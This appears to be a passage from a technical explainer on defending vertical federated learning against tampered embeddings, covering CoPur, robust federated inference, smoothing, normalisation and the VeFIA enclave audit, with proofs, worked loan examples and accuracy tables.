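CoPur is a defence based on this kind of overlap. Liu, Xie and colleagues designed it for sensors that report to one server. They assume that nobody interferes with training, but an attacker may later compromise some of the sensors, which then send arbitrary vectors or nothing. The server would receive the same thing if someone altered or dropped the messages in transit, so the mathematics also covers an attacker on the channel. Liu, Xie and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes, unlike Yao and colleagues, who use a perturbation budget β.

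The server must first learn how unaltered embeddings relate to one another. It trains an autoencoder on the combined embeddings from the protected training phase, with an encoder E that compresses them and a decoder D that reconstructs them. A set of embeddings l counts as consistent if the autoencoder reproduces it exactly, meaning D(E(l)) = l.

At prediction time, the server receives h. It looks for the consistent set that differs from h in the fewest clients' embeddings:

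minimise Σ_(i∈Ω) 1([h − l]_i ≠ 0), subject to D(E(l)) = l

Here Ω is the set of clients whose messages arrived, and [h − l]_i is the part of the difference that belongs to client i, called its block. The sum is the number of clients whose messages must have been altered if l were the true value.

Finding the smallest count is computationally very hard, so CoPur adds up the sizes of the differences instead:

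minimise Σ_(i∈Ω) ‖[h − l]_i‖₂, subject to D(E(l)) = l

A real autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so the practical version allows a total reconstruction error of up to δ. The server starts from the best match among the autoencoder's possible outputs and refines it by gradient descent. It then passes the result through the autoencoder once more and feeds the output to the top model, which the server trained on the autoencoder's outputs.

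Suppose an insurer joins the bank and the finance company, each firm sends one number, and honest numbers are always in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. The true embeddings are (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), but an attacker changes the insurer's number to 2.0. Every consistent set has the form (2t, 3t, 4t), so the server minimises

|0.2 − 2t| + |0.3 − 3t| + |2.0 − 4t|

The sum is 1.6 at the true value, t = 0.1, and 2.0 at t = 0.5, which fits the forged number exactly. The minimum is at 0.1, so the server recovers the true embeddings.

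A simpler defence, manifold projection, puts the received embeddings through the autoencoder once. In this example, that means choosing t by least squares, which gives 0.32 and the set (0.64, 0.96, 1.28). All three numbers are now wrong. If the attacker sends 20 instead of 2, projection gives (5.6, 8.4, 11.2), while CoPur still recovers the correct values. Projection removes only the part of the change that breaks the usual pattern, so a larger change leaves a larger error.

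### When the recovery is exact

CoPur's main theorem gives a condition for recovering the true embeddings. Take any two different sets that the autoencoder can produce, and let v be the difference between them. If up to q of the received embeddings may be false, with q less than half of the number received, then for every choice of q clients the condition requires

Σ_(the other clients) ‖v_i‖ > Σ_(the q chosen clients) ‖v_i‖

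In words, no group of q clients may account for half or more of the difference between any two valid cases. If this holds and the autoencoder rebuilds the true set perfectly, the true set is the only solution.

The proof is short. Let e_i be the change that the attacker made to client i's embedding. The true set differs from the received one only at the corrupted clients, so its cost is Σ‖e_i‖. A rival set that differs from the truth by v costs ‖v_i‖ at each honest client and at least ‖e_i‖ − ‖v_i‖ at each corrupted one. Its total cost is therefore at least

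Σ_(corrupted) ‖e_i‖ + Σ_(honest) ‖v_i‖ − Σ_(corrupted) ‖v_i‖

Under the condition, this is larger than the objective value of the true set. Both values include the term Σ‖e_i‖, so the attacker gains nothing by making larger changes.

In the example with three firms, the condition holds for one false number because 2 + 3 > 4. If the ratio were 2 : 3 : 6, the insurer would outweigh the other two combined, and CoPur would choose the set that fits the forged number. The original count would still find the correct set, because both unaltered numbers fit it and any other set fits at most one number. Replacing the count with a sum of sizes makes the problem manageable, but in some cases the server can tolerate fewer altered embeddings.

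If the attacker is confined to particular clients, the condition needs to hold only for them, but if it can switch between links, the condition must hold for every choice of links. Dropped messages lower the limit because only received embeddings count. With ten clients, CoPur can tolerate at most four false embeddings, or three if two messages are dropped.

A second theorem covers imperfect autoencoders. It requires the honest side to outweigh the corrupted side by more than 2δ whenever two sets are more than Δ apart. The result is then within Δ of what the autoencoder would have produced from the true embeddings. If the top model's prediction doesn't change within that distance, the attack fails. Both theorems assume that the server finds the best solution, but gradient descent through a neural network can stop at a worse one.

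### Identical clients and independent clients

Tolerance is highest when all clients send identical embeddings. Every block of v is then the same size, so the condition becomes a simple majority:

| Embeddings received | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most false embeddings the server can tolerate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

These upper limits are low for the systems that companies build. With two parties, the server can't tolerate any altered embeddings, even if both parties send the same information. With three or four parties, it can tolerate at most one.

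At the other extreme, the server can't tolerate even one altered embedding if two valid cases differ in only one client's embedding. Suppose two applicants look the same to the bank and the insurer, but one has a large share portfolio and the other has none. If an attacker replaces one applicant's finance embedding with the other's, the resulting set matches a real kind of customer, so the server has no inconsistency to correct. Adding more clients doesn't help if their embeddings are also the same for both applicants.

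This second case is a problem for VFL because the more a client adds to the prediction, the less the other clients can check it. Sensors that observe the same event provide much more overlapping information, so CoPur suits them better.

Overlap also gives some protection against replay, because CoPur can detect a recorded embedding that doesn't match the rest. If the attacker replays another customer's complete set, the embeddings all match each other and CoPur can't detect the replay.

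In principle, an operator could calculate a trained system's tolerance. If the decoder's last layer is linear, the operator would need to find the smallest share of any difference that can fall on the honest clients. A share above 0.5 is enough. With ten identical clients and one false embedding, the share is 0.9. Liu, Xie and colleagues leave an algorithm for calculating this share to future work, so their experiments show how well CoPur withstood particular attacks, but not how many false embeddings the trained systems were certain to tolerate.

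### Tests on sensors and photographs

The first dataset, ExtraSensory, contains readings from a person's smartphone and smartwatch, which the model uses to predict whether the person is sitting. Liu, Xie and colleagues used one person's data, with 1,721 samples for training and 465 for testing. They divided the data, which included accelerometer readings, microphone readings and the time of day, among ten clients. The second dataset, NUS-WIDE, contains photographs with text tags, and the photographs are grouped into five classes. Two clients held image features and two held text features.

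In the targeted attack, one compromised client used the top model's gradients and the honest embeddings to compute its forgery. In the untargeted attack, it just multiplied its own embedding by −10. A channel attacker could do the same with no knowledge of the model and no queries, although the change would far exceed β. The table combines results from the paper and its *Supplemental Material for CoPur*:

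| Test | No defence | Projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraSensory, no attack | 83.5% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| ExtraSensory, targeted | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
| ExtraSensory, untargeted | 69.6% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| NUS-WIDE, targeted | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| NUS-WIDE, untargeted | 68.4% | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| NUS-WIDE, untargeted, one other client silent | 61.7% | 52.1% | 74.1% |

CoPur had the highest accuracy in every attack shown, and it did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. Its advantage over projection was small in the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE and much larger in the others. Some of the averages are unstable. For example, projection's accuracy under the targeted attack on ExtraSensory had a standard deviation of 35.7 points.

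The compromised client on ExtraSensory held only the time of day, yet it cut the undefended model's accuracy by more than half. Even a minor client can do a lot of damage when nothing limits how much it can change its embedding. Adversarial training, which trains the top model on forged embeddings, lowered accuracy under this attack even further, to 19.8% with the standard version and to zero with a version that forged one client's embedding at a time.

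Liu, Xie and colleagues also increased the number of clients that reversed their embeddings. With three out of ten, CoPur's accuracy remained very high. With four, it fell noticeably but stayed above that of the other defences. No ten-client system could tolerate more than four, and these clients were far from identical.

No test included an attacker who adapted to CoPur. The targeted attack was designed to fool the top model without accounting for the purification step. When the theorem's condition holds and the search succeeds, adapting would not help, because the theorem covers every possible change. When the condition doesn't hold, an attacker could look for a forgery that pulls the search towards a consistent set with the outcome the attacker wants. Liu, Xie and colleagues gave projection a harder test, choosing the sign reversal partly because projection handles it badly.

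CoPur also takes a few seconds per prediction, which is acceptable for a loan application but too slow for a card payment. It needs clean embeddings to train its autoencoder. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker gains access to the link only after training, but much less reasonable if the attacker is an insider, who supplies some of the training embeddings.

### When every client can predict alone

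The server can take something close to a vote if each client sends a complete prediction. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) study this arrangement in *Robust Federated Inference*. Each of n clients has a full classifier and sends the server a probability for every class. An attacker may replace the answers of up to f clients, where f is less than n/2. The probabilities mean the same thing whichever client sends them, so the server can average them.

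An ordinary average is easy to manipulate. Suppose four honest clients give "approve" probabilities of 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, and an attacker changes a fifth client's answer to 1.0. The average is 0.55, so the server approves the loan. A trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values for each class before averaging. With f = 1, it leaves 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the server refuses the loan.

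The trimmed mean stays close to the honest average, but a small error can still change the decision. If the honest average is 0.501 for one class and 0.499 for another, an error of 0.002 in each is enough. Dhasade and colleagues therefore derive a guarantee that depends on the margin, the gap between the two most probable classes. The decision is safe if the margin is at least

2 · (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σ, where κ = (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

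Here σ measures how much the honest clients disagree. It is the largest standard deviation of their probabilities for any one class. With 17 clients and four false answers, the margin must be at least 5.6σ. A margin of 0.3 is enough only if σ is below about 0.054, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the honest clients nearly agree.

Dhasade and colleagues also trained a neural network, DeepSet-TM, to combine the answers. It treats all clients alike, has practised on forged answers, and applies a trimmed mean to its internal values. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks, with 17 clients and four attackers:

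| Dataset | Ordinary average | Best simple robust rule | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 24.6% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News (news articles) | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

In four of the six attacks, the attacker knew how the server combined the answers, so this evaluation tests resistance to adaptive attackers much better than the evaluation of CoPur did. The simple rules helped little, improving on an ordinary average by less than six points.

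In this setting, CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to the level of guessing when one client multiplied its reversed answer by 16, or when four clients attacked at once. Under the theorem, the size of the change shouldn't matter, so either the theorem's condition did not hold or the search failed. The result doesn't transfer directly to VFL, because the clients sent scores from complete classifiers instead of embeddings, but it is still a reason to test CoPur on each new system before relying on it.

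A bank and its partners could imitate this arrangement by having each firm train a separate model on its own records. Every firm would need the loan outcomes to train its model, and the combined system would miss patterns that appear only when the records are joined. With two firms, f would still have to be zero.

### Smoothing, dropout and projection

Yao and colleagues tested three defences against their channel attack, using the FashionMNIST model with seven clients. They did not test CoPur.

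In randomised smoothing, the server adds random noise to the embeddings, runs the top model 100 times and takes a majority vote. All 100 copies contain the same forgery, so the vote can't expose a dishonest client. Smoothing helps only if the forged change is small enough for the noise to mask it. Dropout makes the top model less dependent on any one unit, and Yao and colleagues added it after every activation layer with a probability of 0.3. For manifold projection, they placed an autoencoder in front of the top model.

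Smoothing, dropout and projection all lowered the success rate of targeted attacks at β = 0.3. For untargeted attacks at β = 0.1, smoothing and dropout made only a marginal difference, while projection reduced the success rate by 35% to 72%. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative reductions. Some forged embeddings still got past the defenses.

The limit on the attacker probably helped projection here. The amount that projection fails to remove grows with the size of the change, and β = 0.1 keeps the change small. In the tests of CoPur, which had no such limit, projection and smoothing were both unreliable. Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies raised accuracy under the targeted attack from 4.5% to 41.8% on NUS-WIDE, but only from 40.4% to 42.4% on ExtraSensory.

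Yao and colleagues' attack adapts somewhat to a defended server, because it learns from whatever the server returns. But they don't report trying to redesign it to get past the defences. Against smoothing, an attacker could use larger probes or average several answers. Against projection, it could collect honest embeddings and confine its changes to directions in which they naturally vary, which an autoencoder would tend to preserve. This would be harder for an attacker on only two of seven links, since it couldn't see how the embeddings on those two normally vary with the other five.

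### Normalisation and its limits

Qiu and colleagues first tested normalisation as a defence against their poisoning insider. It rescales each client's embedding so that no client can gain influence by sending very large numbers. This worked well when the insider held a small share of the features. On a bankruptcy dataset, an insider with 10% of the features succeeded over 99% of the time without normalisation and 30% of the time with it. On MNIST, normalisation cut the success rate of an insider with 30% of the features from 85% to zero. The attacks remained effective when the insider held more than half of the features.

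Normalisation would undo the tenfold amplification in the sign-reversal attack, but not the reversal itself. Part of its benefit may also be specific to Qiu and colleagues' attack, which estimates gradients one number at a time. They expected normalisation to interfere with that estimation. Yao and colleagues' method changes all the numbers at once and might be less affected, but nobody has tested this.

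Dropout was less useful. Qiu and colleagues gave the insider 30% of the features and varied the dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.9. On two tabular datasets, dropout made almost no difference, and at 0.9 the replay attack became more successful, perhaps because dropout weakened the honest party's influence too. On the image datasets, high dropout rates almost stopped the attack that computes a forged embedding, but they also made the model's predictions close to random guesses.

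Qiu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as rapid and unacceptable for VFL but give no figures, so readers cannot choose a dropout rate from their results. They also say that their defences usually reduce accuracy, but give no separate figure for normalisation. They did not modify the attacks to get around either defence.

### Recomputing a secret sample

An audit checks how the client produced an embedding, so it can catch a false one that is consistent with all the others. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* proposes such an audit, called VeFIA, to detect the insider attack VeFIT. VeFIA requires a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on the finance company's computer. The company can neither read nor change the contents of this sealed area of the processor.

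The audit works as follows:

1. Before the firms match their customers, the enclave stores a hash of the finance company's data. After training, the bank tests the model's accuracy and the enclave stores a hash of the approved bottom model.
2. When the bank requests predictions, the finance company computes all the embeddings on its usual hardware.
3. The bank secretly sends the enclave a random selection of the same customer IDs. The enclave checks the data and the model against the hashes and runs the first layers. It passes the results to a neutral coordinator, which runs the remaining layers.
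4. The bank compares these embeddings with the ones the finance company supplied. Any difference reveals tampering.

The finance company doesn't know which customers the bank will check, so it can't behave honestly only for those. Suppose the bank requests N predictions, the finance company alters a share K of them, and the bank checks a share W. The probability of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

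where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the bank checks 100 of 1,000 applications and 20 are false, it has an 88% chance of catching one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%.

The headline result is that VeFIA detects tampering with a probability of 99.99% once more than 5.4% of predictions are false. That figure is an average of four very different results:

| Dataset | Share checked | False share needed in tests | False share needed by the formula |
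|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 34.4% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Credit-card fraud | 39.6% | 0.0104% | 0.0112% |
| Medical images | 0.42% | 10.40% | 11.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 11.21% | 16.15% |

The last column, which averages about 7%, is safer to rely on because the formula is exact for a random selection. With 11.21% false on CIFAR-10, the formula gives a detection rate of about 99.8%.

The audit would catch a single altered prediction only at the rate in the second column. It would therefore protect a bank fairly well against one fraudulent loan if the bank's model is as simple as those used for the tabular data, but hardly at all if the model is as heavy as the image models. But if the bank treated every upload as a separate prediction and checked 0.35% of them, it would catch an attacker who sent 2,000 altered versions of one embedding about 99.9% of the time. A replayed embedding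 needs only one upload, so it would usually go undetected.

VeFIA's audit reportedly adds little delay because it runs in parallel with the ordinary predictions and takes about as long, with an average difference of 0.56%. The times are close largely because VeFIA checks only as many samples as it can finish in the time available, which is also why it checks so few on the slower image models. Accuracy fell by only 0.51 percentage points on average, because the system also trains the bottom model to hide private data from the coordinator. The firms need suitable processors and a coordinator that doesn't collude with either of them.

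In the tests, the comparison caught every false embedding it checked and raised no false alarms. The share of false predictions ranged from 1% to 90%, but no attacker chose a low rate to avoid the audit or tried to interfere with the enclave. Because the selection is secret, an adaptive insider's simplest option is to cheat rarely, and the formula gives the odds in that case.

VeFIA should also catch some changes made in transit, though nobody has tested this. If a channel attacker alters an embedding between the finance company and the coordinator, it will not match the enclave's version. The same would happen if the attacker swapped the customer ID in the bank's request, provided that the enclave received the correct ID over its own protected connection. The link from the coordinator to the bank is weaker because it carries both versions, so an attacker there could make the same change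 to each unless the messages were authenticated.

Even when the audit catches such a change, the bank would blame the wrong party, because VeFIA treats every mismatch as tampering by the finance company. The bank would need signed embeddings to distinguish that tampering from changes made in transit.
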